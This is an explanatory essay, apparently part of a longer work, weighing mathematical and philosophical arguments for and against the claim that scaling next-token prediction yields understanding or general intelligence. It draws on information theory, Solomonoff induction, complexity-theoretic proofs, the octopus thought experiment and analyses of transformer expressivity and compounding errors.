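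The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no suitable reference class or established theory behind them, and that governments should not base costly policies on them. Their criticism is strongest against precautions that are justified only if a particular small probability estimate is right. A 1 per cent chance might justify an expensive measure that a 0.01 per cent chance would not, and nobody can currently tell the two apart. The criticism is much weaker against cheap measures, or those that would be useful anyway, such as better testing of the systems that companies already sell.

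## Mathematical arguments that prediction requires understanding

Some proponents try to derive the sufficiency claim from accepted mathematics. The best-known argument is that a model can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss only by learning about whatever produced the text.

### The error a model can avoid

No predictor of text can reach a loss of zero, because writers make choices that nobody could foresee. Information theory therefore divides the cross-entropy into two parts, as Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, set out:

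cross-entropy = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Here P is the true probability distribution of the next token given the preceding text, and Q is the model's predicted distribution. The entropy H(P) is the loss that remains even when the model predicts P exactly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the extra loss from predicting Q instead of P. It is the average of log₂(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P, and it is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P.

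Suppose the next word in some context is "yes" three times out of four and "no" the rest. The entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and it can remove the avoidable 0.19 bits only by raising its estimate for "yes" to three quarters.

Training cannot change the entropy, which is a property of the text, so it can improve prediction only by reducing the divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when the model gives every token its true probability. Those probabilities depend on the process that produced the text, including what the writer knows and wants and the events the writer is describing. In a record of a chess game, for example, the likely next move depends on where the pieces stand, although the record lists only the moves. A perfect predictor must therefore respond to everything about the source that affects what comes next,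 and proponents hold that this amounts to understanding the source.

The argument is sound up to that last step, which depends on what counts as understanding. It is also about a perfect predictor, which nobody has built.

Sutskever argues that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. One objection is that a model that learns to predict what people write can only copy people. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever replied that one could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought there was a good chance that the model could extrapolate how they would behave. The decomposition of the loss neither supports nor contradicts this reply, because if the person doesn't exist, they wrote none of the training text, and the training loss can't measure whether the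 extrapolation is right. In November 2025, Sutskever discussed the problems with pretraining and the contrast between models' strong test results and their limited economic impact (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*, 2025).

Yudkowsky argued against the same objection by comparing writing a text with predicting it. Someone can choose the primes 101 and 103, multiply them and write "10403 = 101 × 103". A predictor that has seen only "10403 =" has to factor the number, which becomes far harder than multiplying as the numbers grow. People also spend hours writing passages that a model has to predict immediately, and the results section of a scientific paper may report findings nobody could have worked out beforehand. Yudkowsky concludes that models such as GPT are predictors rather than imitators, and that nothing in their task limits them to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text.

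He is right about the task, but the difficulty of a task does not reliably show what a system will learn from it. Lottery numbers are extremely hard to predict, and the many people who try do not get better at it. A model with limited computing power lowers its loss most by learning what it can predict with little computation. It will not learn to factor large numbers merely because doing so would improve its predictions on a few web pages.

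### How much it pays to learn addition

Suppose the training text contains sums such as "347 + 285 = 632", and the next token is a digit of the answer. A model that cannot add and treats all ten digits as equally likely has a loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits on that token. Learning to compute the answer would reduce that loss to zero.

However, if such digits make up one token in a million, learning addition lowers the average loss by only 3.32 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.000003 bits per token. That is one or two millionths of GPT-3's loss, so the pressure to learn addition is weak.

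A model can also get much of this gain without learning to add. If it narrows the first digit to two equally likely candidates by estimating the rough size of the answer, its loss on that digit falls from 3.32 bits to 1, which is 70 per cent of the possible gain. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model can get it right by memorising 100 pairs. A general procedure therefore has an advantage only in reducing the loss that remains after such shortcuts.

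The gain is small on average but adds up over the whole training text. If one token in a million is such a digit, a text of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 million of them, and predicting them all correctly saves about 33 million bits. A program for addition needs at most a few thousand bits. A learner that found the shortest overall description of the text would therefore learn to add, as in Branwen's account, where sub-models that memorise lose out to one that does arithmetic. Whether real training finds that description depends on the model's capacity and on whether the learning algorithm can get from the shortcuts to the procedure for addition.

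### Prediction as compression

Weighing the bits saved against the length of a program makes sense because prediction and compression are equivalent. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a way of shrinking files, by storing each token in about −log₂ Q bits, which is what that token adds to the loss. The length of the compressed text is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss. Anyone who wants to restore the text also needs the model, so the full description has two parts:

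K(X) ≤ K(M) + L(X) + constant

K(X), the Kolmogorov complexity of the text X, is the length of the shortest program that prints X. K(M) is the length of the shortest description of the model M, and L(X) is the length of the text after the model compresses it.

When both parts count, a rule gives a shorter total than a table. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a table of the answers would take up about 9 million bits, over a thousand times more than a program that adds. But the cross-entropy loss measures only L(X). Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, and the loss is no higher if the network uses them to store a table. Any preference for short rules has to come from the network's architecture and learning algorithm. Such a preference is an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

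Pan and colleagues use this two-part description to work out what a model of limited size should learn first. It should store patterns that occur everywhere, such as grammar, then common facts, and then rarer facts as its size increases. They tested this by training models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. The smaller models learned only the frequent facts. They gave wrong answers about facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size, even when those facts had appeared many times in training.

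Addition differs from such facts because every sum in the text is an example of the same rule. A model that represents sums as one pattern encounters that pattern often, while a model that represents "347 + 285" and "612 + 194" as separate facts encounters each very rarely. The frequency of a skill therefore depends partly on how the model already represents the text, which the compression argument does not specify.

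### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that prefers short rules. It considers every possible computer program and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It discards the programs whose output does not match the data so far and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the rest. If the data so far are 2, 4, 6, 8, a program that prints the even numbers has a relatively large weight because it is short. A program that prints the same four numbers and then 77 has to specify the exception. If that takes 20 more bits, its weight is about a million times smaller.

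Hutter published a bound on this predictor's errors, which Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, build on. Let μ be the true source of a sequence of bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the squared difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one, averaged over the sequences the source might have produced. Over an endless sequence, these expected squared errors add up to no more than

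½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + constant

For a source that a 1,000-bit program can describe, the sum of the expected squared errors is at most about 347, leaving out the constant, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most about 35,000 steps, however long the sequence is. This is a rigorous version of the idea that a good enough predictor ends up with the source's own probabilities, and it holds for every source a computer could simulate. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, so the bound matters for language models only if they closely approximate that method.

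Wan and Mei claim that training a model approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs, and that next-token prediction approximates his method of induction. They combine a trained model with a compressed string, a count of decoding steps and a random seed, and treat the combination as a program that prints the string. The total weight of all such programs cannot exceed Solomonoff's total, which includes every program that prints the string. As the loss falls, the compressed string gets shorter and the weight of these programs rises towards Solomonoff's total. Wan and Mei use this claim to explain why models improve with size and learn from examples in a prompt.

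*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) replies that a rising lower bound may still be far below the quantity it bounds. Wan and Mei's proof does not establish that all the other programs carry little weight, and according to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the paper assumes that the two totals are close. The proof also moves the model's parameters into the reference computer, so they no longer add to the length of any program. This is legitimate because changing the computer alters program lengths by at most a constant, but here the constant is about as large as the model itself, which may be many billions of bits.

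Wan and Mei also tested a practical consequence of their theory. Models classified texts better when the examples in the prompt were ones on which the model had been less confident. This fits their theory, but it also fits the ordinary idea that people and machines learn more from what they don't yet know, so it is weak evidence for the Solomonoff account in particular.

Zenil and colleagues mainly argue that the cross-entropy loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text and contains no term that weights programs by their length. Training with more computing power on the same objective brings a model closer to the same optimum but does not add such a term. They claim only that the loss does not by itself produce something like Solomonoff induction, not that a neural network could never learn it.

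They also report measurements on 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, that had to predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, the researchers listed 177,591 simple programs that generate such sequences and weighted them by length, as Solomonoff would. They also used a standard code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this counting code a weight of 10 per cent can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every language model had fallen further behind than that on its worst sequence. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. When the test was extended to 256 digits, three of the best models levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

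The experiment is good evidence that these models do not behave like that mixture. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture that gave the counting code a smaller weight could fall 13 bits behind. They also had to ignore any probability that a model put on tokens other than the three digits, which was up to 83 per cent for one model. They found no reliable effect of model size. They describe newer systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra as no longer purely statistical language models, so the measurements are weak evidence about those systems.

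Another of their experiments separates predicting the next symbol from finding the rule behind it. They gave several methods the first 16 bits of sequences from 48 hidden rules and asked for the next 64. Context-tree weighting, a statistical method, had a loss of 0.81 bits on the next bit, far lower than a small neural network's 6.89, but both got only about 54 per cent of the 64 bits right. Methods that searched a list of candidate rules got between 64 and 75 per cent. These methods had a great advantage because the list contained the right rule, whereas the network had only the 16 bits to train on. Giving all the matching rules equal weight got 75 per cent and favouring the short ones got 65, so the list seems to have mattered more than Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

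Without the link to Solomonoff induction, its guarantee that prediction errors will approach zero does not apply to language models. They may still predict well, but explaining why would require facts about neural networks and text rather than a general theorem about induction.

### Agents that must encode a model of their world

In a separate line of proof, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent sufficiently competent at reaching goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one.

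Their agent operates in an environment with a finite number of states, which it can observe fully. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A simple goal is to reach a given state, either at the next step or eventually. A harder goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must succeed at every goal of this kind with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

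The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. The agent can succeed in either of two ways. It can pull a left-hand lever, after which the door must open at most 40 times in the next 100 presses, or a right-hand lever, after which the door must open more than 40 times. A competent agent will pull the lever that gives it the better chance, so its choice reveals whether P is likely to be above or below about 0.4. Repeating the question with other numbers shows where the agent switches levers, and this gives an estimate of P. The error of such estimates is at most

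√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and about 0.033 if it can handle 501. Long goals make up for a high failure rate, so even with δ = 0.9, the limit at 501 steps is only 0.1. The limit is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and 501 steps, it is about 0.002, twice the event's probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

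The guarantee requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal the proof uses, which few real agents would. Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from them with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

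The paper's second theorem covers agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without encoding the transition probabilities, because it can pick the action most likely to succeed by ranking the actions, without encoding how likely any of them is to succeed.

Neither theorem transfers directly to a text predictor. During pretraining, a language model has no goals to reach and takes no actions, and its predictions do not change what comes next in the text. The text also leaves out most of the state of the world. Although a language model predicts only one step ahead, the second theorem does not count against it, because the agent in that theorem reveals only which action it prefers, while a language model outputs its probabilities directly. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities of the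 next state, so by their definition an accurate text predictor already has a model of the text. Whether it also has a model of the world that the text describes remains in dispute.

Reinforcement learning brings language models closer to meeting the conditions of the first theorem, because it trains them on tasks with many steps. Even then, the theorem does not support the sufficiency claim. It shows that a generally competent agent must have learned a world model, but gives no reason to expect prediction to make an agent competent. Richens and colleagues point out that general competence must be at least as hard to achieve as an accurate model of the environment, and impossibility proofs reach much stronger conclusions about this difficulty. They also note that their result does not show that an agent uses the model when it plans.

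*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose levers by tossing a coin would do half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for goals of 51 steps and 0.046 for goals of 501. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, much simpler goals with only two alternatives are enough.

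The goals in the extension concern the hidden state of the environment, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes observes that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. A language model's situation is closer to this exception than to the theorem, because the model has access to the world only through text and pretraining scores it only on tokens, which it can observe.

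### Recovering the concepts behind a text

Another result concerns next-token prediction itself. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a mood, generate both the context and the next token. Each concept has a limited number of possible values. They then ask whether a model that sees only the text must end up representing the concepts. Under their assumptions, the model's internal representation f(x) of a context x is approximately

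f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of each combination of concepts c, given the context. A is a fixed table of numbers that mixes these entries, and b is a fixed shift, so the representation is a linear mixture of what the context implies about the hidden concepts. This would explain why researchers can often find a direction inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as gender or truthfulness.

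The theorem assumes that training has reached the true next-token probabilities. It also assumes that the model's final layer distinguishes a varied enough set of tokens, and that swapping one for another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. Finally, the context and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced them. Liu and colleagues argue that these conditions are mild, and they report results consistent with the theorem on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. The last condition seems demanding for ordinary writing, because the next word often doesn't show whether a short sentence is sincere or sarcastic.

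A mixture can also lose information. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while a model's representation of a context typically has a few thousand numbers, so it cannot in general preserve the probability of every combination separately. The result still goes further than the cross-entropy argument, because it connects prediction with what is inside the network. However, the concepts it connects to prediction are those that generated the text in the mathematical model, and these need not be the ones that govern the world.

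### From the text to the world, and from the world to the human mind

The best prediction of a text can differ from the truth. Suppose that 2 per cent of the answer digits in the sums in a training text are wrong. The best predictor then gives the correct digit a probability of 98 per cent and spreads the rest over the other nine. The unavoidable loss rises from zero to about 0.2 bits per digit, and a model that gave the correct digit a probability of 100 per cent would have an infinite loss the first time the text contained a mistake. The best predictor must therefore be able to add and to estimate how often people get sums wrong. Getting it to give the right answer is a separate problem, which later training or a well-chosen prompt may solve.

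Different worlds can also produce the same text. If a text records only that two things occur together, a model can predict it perfectly without knowing which causes the other. A human reader would face the same limit. But people also write about experiments in which somebody changed one thing and watched the other, and a model can learn causes from those reports. Learning causes is harder where nobody has yet done the experiment.

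The divergence D(P‖Q) is an average over text that the source produces, so contexts that never occur contribute nothing to it. A model could match the source perfectly on all such text and still fail in a situation that nobody has written about. General intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, and a model's performance on those depends on its inductive bias.

The convergence claim is harder to defend, because how well a model predicts cannot by itself establish that the model thinks as people do. Two programs that always give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one works like a human brain and the other works very differently. Solomonoff's predictor does not single out the human method either, because it combines every program that fits the data.

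In a talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever added the assumption that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones. He suggested that what a large network does when it guesses the next word very well may therefore not be very different from what people do when they speak. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training task. He argued that predicting all the text on the internet is a different and harder task than being a human, so he would be surprised if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

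Similar components can carry out very different procedures, just as one kind of computer chip can run many different programs. A different task does not guarantee a different procedure either, because predicting a person's systematic mistakes may be easiest for a model that goes through the same steps as the person. People and language models also work under different limits. A person can stop and think for a minute before writing the next word, while a language model without a chain of thought must compute it in a fixed number of layers. A method that suits one may therefore be too slow or require too much computation for the other.

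## Arguments that learning from data cannot get there

The arguments from prediction leave open whether training can find the computations that very good prediction would require. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts critics' arguments that it cannot. He uses the theory of computation, which studies what computers can do and what resources they need. Some critics hold that no computer could use language as people do, or that any computer would need an impossible amount of time. Others hold that a language model cannot represent the necessary procedure, whatever values its parameters take, or that it could represent the procedure but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments depend on the last claim, even when they sound like one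 of the others.

### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious argument about learning takes the form of a mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a system that behaves like a person. Dr Ingenia has error-free examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

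Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. The examples come from a probability distribution called D. It takes up to n bits to describe a situation, so n measures how complex situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

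Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like in a given situation, that rate is 1 per cent, and the program only has to beat it by a small margin ε(n). The learning method only has to find such a program with some small probability δ(n). Neither ε(n) nor δ(n) may shrink faster than a fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

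A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable, because a tractable method for it would also solve another problem known to be intractable.

That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size is right more often than

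1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, the advantage over guessing is at most 2^(−100), which nobody could ever detect. The solver has to say which of the two is true. They could hardly be further apart, yet a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no tractable method can tell them apart, given standard conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

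Suppose someone had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour. One of the two possible behaviours is correct, so the chance rate is one half. The method returns a program, which they test on new samples. Because the method may succeed only occasionally, they repeat this many times and keep the best program. If each run succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 500 runs will include at least one success with a probability of 99.3 per cent. If a perfect program exists, the best program found will beat chance by a measurable margin. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can. They can therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance by checking the best program's score. Every step is tractable, so this contradicts Hirahara's result, and the method cannot exist.

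Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in loose tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because tractably modeling each capacity and combining the models would be a tractable way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out.

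In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy replies that D changes its meaning during the argument, from the distribution of human behaviour to any distribution a computer can sample from in a reasonable time. The samples from Perfect-vs-Chance may therefore have nothing to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those samples, and there would be no contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that learns from every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn.

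Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learner that expects such regularities has an easier task. Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well if one replaced human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then imply that learning those labels is intractable, yet neural networks learned them successfully in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey.

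Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. This does not follow, because although perfect data and a low standard of success make Dr Ingenia's task easier, the proof also makes it harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution.

One possible answer is that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. Such distributions still include ones that produce gibberish, or that scramble each situation with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to undo. A better answer might be that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some of what they do is as hard to learn as anything in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and use pen and paper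 for long calculations. If the training data include the written steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn to predict the coded messages, so failing to do so would not show a lack of intelligence.

Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence. They do not answer Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. Radboud University's news item on the article reports that they compare AI models to tide tables, which, like Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, gave good predictions before anyone could explain why they worked.

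Existing language models are a problem for the theorem as a claim about real behaviour. Writing is a human behaviour, and a word picked at random from a large vocabulary would almost never be a plausible next word. Even old language models do far better than that, although the theorem is supposed to rule out doing even slightly better than chance. Its defenders could correctly reply that it concerns what happens as situations become more complex without limit. But then it gives no figure for the situations people actually face, so it cannot support a forecast about the next few decades.

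Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce a system with human-level language, then either humans are an astronomically unlikely accident or the conjectures behind these intractability proofs are false. This is a good objection to the idea that minds are intractable to make by any means, but it is weaker against the claim that nobody can make one from records of behaviour, because evolution did not start from such records. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machine learning will succeed. The theorem leaves open whether a learner with a suitable inductive bias for human behaviour exists.

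### The octopus

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is trained on. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) distinguishes the form of language, the marks or sounds, from its meaning, the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it. These intentions usually concern something outside language. A text corpus contains the expressions but not the intentions, so in their view it gives a system no way to learn the relation between them.

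They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can get away with vague praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus does not know what bears and sticks are, and has nothing useful to say.

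The story supports two arguments, which Guerzhoy classifies separately. The first is a prediction that a system that learns from text will not learn enough about the world to cope with new situations. The second is that learning meaning from form is impossible in principle, so even a system that coped perfectly would understand nothing.

The prediction has not held up well. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the question about the bear and got useless replies, but a current chatbot gives sensible advice. However, the chatbot's training text included a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies, while the octopus saw only the messages of two islanders. A fairer test would use an object or a danger that nobody had written about.

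The argument about meaning depends on what meaning is. *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends the view that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts and which inferences it allows. Someone who understands "widow" knows that a widow was married, that her spouse has died and that she may marry again. A person can know this without having a particular widow to point to, and all of it is in text. This view works well for words such as "widow" and "prime number". It is less convincing for "sour", because a person who knew every sentence about lemons but had never tasted anything would seem to be missing part of the meaning.

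Another reply is that the structure of text reflects the structure of the world. A model can learn from text that north is opposite to south and that orange is closer to red than to blue, and enough of these relations may leave few ways to match words with things. Some ambiguity can remain. If a language swapped "left" and "right" everywhere, its sentences about which things were on the same side would still be consistent, so text alone might never reveal which side was which. But a single demonstration would resolve this for every sentence. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this idea in 2022 by showing GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid made of text characters. The model could often work out related words such as "right" that it had not been shown in the grid, while smaller models struggled. A model that has learned these relations from text may therefore need little else to connect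 its words to the world.

Many developers now supply such connections by training models on images and sound along with text. Bender and Koller argued only about learning from form, and they accepted that data linking words to something outside language could make some meaning learnable. Reinforcement learning provides another link. A model that writes a program and learns from whether it runs has evidence about what the program does, which reading code alone would not give it. If Bender and Koller are right about form, they have refuted the claim that scaling up text prediction alone leads to understanding, but not the same claim about systems trained in these other ways.

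The octopus argument is weaker against the sufficiency claim if general intelligence means being able to do a wide range of work. An octopus that always gave A good advice would meet that standard, whether or not it meant anything by its words.

### What one pass through a network can compute

Some critics argue that a neural network's design limits what it can compute. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer processes all the tokens at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that this limits the problems a transformer can solve before producing its next token. If the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, those problems all belong to a class called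 TC⁰. A circuit can solve any problem in this class with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, and gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists swaps between them. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the swaps one at a time, so a longer list takes more steps. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no circuit family in TC⁰ can solve this problem for lists of every length.

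In practice, a transformer with enough layers could handle very long lists of swaps before its fixed depth became a problem. Two successive swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement, and so can two successive rearrangements. If a network combines neighbouring pairs at each stage, 1,000 swaps take only 10 stages and a million take 20. For other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit whose gates depend on earlier gates, nobody knows such a shortcut, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

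A chain of thought removes the restriction. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each line requires only a small calculation based on the one before. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit depends on the number of written steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve problems like tracking the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a suitably designed transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most calculations people would consider feasible.

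These results also bear on the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Guerzhoy takes as a comparison of language models to n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word only from a fixed number of preceding words. It cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, because the digits it needs will eventually be too far back. A transformer with a chain of thought has no such limit in principle, so the comparison fails if it is about what a model can represent.

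But a proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them. For example, strings of 50 random bits can be labeled by whether they have an odd number of 1s in certain hidden positions. A small network with the right parameters can compute this label easily. There are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of positions, though, and every wrong set predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Almost no small change to the parameters lowers the loss until the network has nearly found the answer, so the usual training method can take impossibly long if many positions are hidden.

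A textbook method for solving equations would find the hidden positions from a little over 50 correct examples, so a problem that is nearly impossible for one learning method can be easy for another. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a network can also learn this kind of problem efficiently if its training examples include the intermediate results. Much human writing, such as textbooks, contains worked steps, and developers also train models on chains of thought. Neither source helps with skills whose steps nobody has written down, unless reinforcement learning can find the steps by trial and error. Trial and error works badly when the model never succeeds by accident, because there is then no success to reward.

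### LeCun's compounding errors

Writing answers one token at a time creates a different worry. LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that every token carries some risk of taking the answer off course, and that a model that generates text in this way cannot recover. If the probability of an error is e at each step, the probability that an answer of n steps has none is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the probability of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Halving the error rate raises this probability only to about 8 per cent. LeCun concluded that the problem was exponential and could not be fixed without a major redesign.

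The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent and cannot be corrected. Neither has to be true of a language model. Suppose a model misunderstands 1 per cent of questions and gets every token of those answers wrong. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 99 per cent of its answers contain no errors. If every 500-token answer instead contained exactly five errors, the average would also be 1 per cent, but no answer would be free of errors. We can therefore infer very little about how often long answers succeed from the average error rate alone.

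Correction matters just as much. Let c be the probability that the model notices an error and repairs it. The chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is then

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A chain of thought lets a model go back over its work and catch errors. If it catches nine errors in ten, its chance of success rises from 0.7 per cent to about 61 per cent, and if it catches 99 in 100, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Where a program can check the answer, a developer can also run the model repeatedly. Even at 0.7 per cent per attempt, 500 independent attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

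The formula also treats every token as equally important, although most wordings can vary without harm. It would apply to people too, who make mistakes at individual steps of a long proof or program but finish such work because they can check it.

However, dependence between errors can make results worse than the formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long, simple task, so they only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the text so far contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. This supports part of LeCun's concern about models that answer directly, but counts against his claim that only a major redesign could help.

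The formula also supports the case for scaling. If errors are independent and cannot be corrected, a model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 0.1 per cent, it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy looks small in a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times longer feasible. LeCun's argument still serves as a warning, but only about long tasks in which errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

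### What text prediction may leave out

Other critics think that human learning has something that training on a fixed body of data lacks. The most obvious difference is how much data each needs. By the age of about 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while developers train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as much. Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considered a basic problem.

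Defenders of scaling often reply that evolution did much of a child's training in advance. The genome holds too little knowledge for this to fully explain children's efficiency, but it could contain a very good inductive bias, which critics say the models lack. Poor sample efficiency is a serious objection to the sufficiency claim under Chollet's definition of intelligence and a weaker one under OpenAI's. Models with poor sample efficiency should do badly in areas where examples are scarce and developers cannot generate more.

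In a 2025 talk, Chollet drew a related distinction between having many skills and being able to handle something new. He said that enlarging pretrained models had barely improved their results on ARC, his test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and that progress came once systems began to adapt while working on a problem. A version of ARC previewed that July consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. If he is right, more pretraining alone will do little to improve results on such games. If systems that also use reinforcement learning and long chains of thought do well on them, that would be a success for learning from data in a broad sense, but it would not contradict his claim about pretraining.

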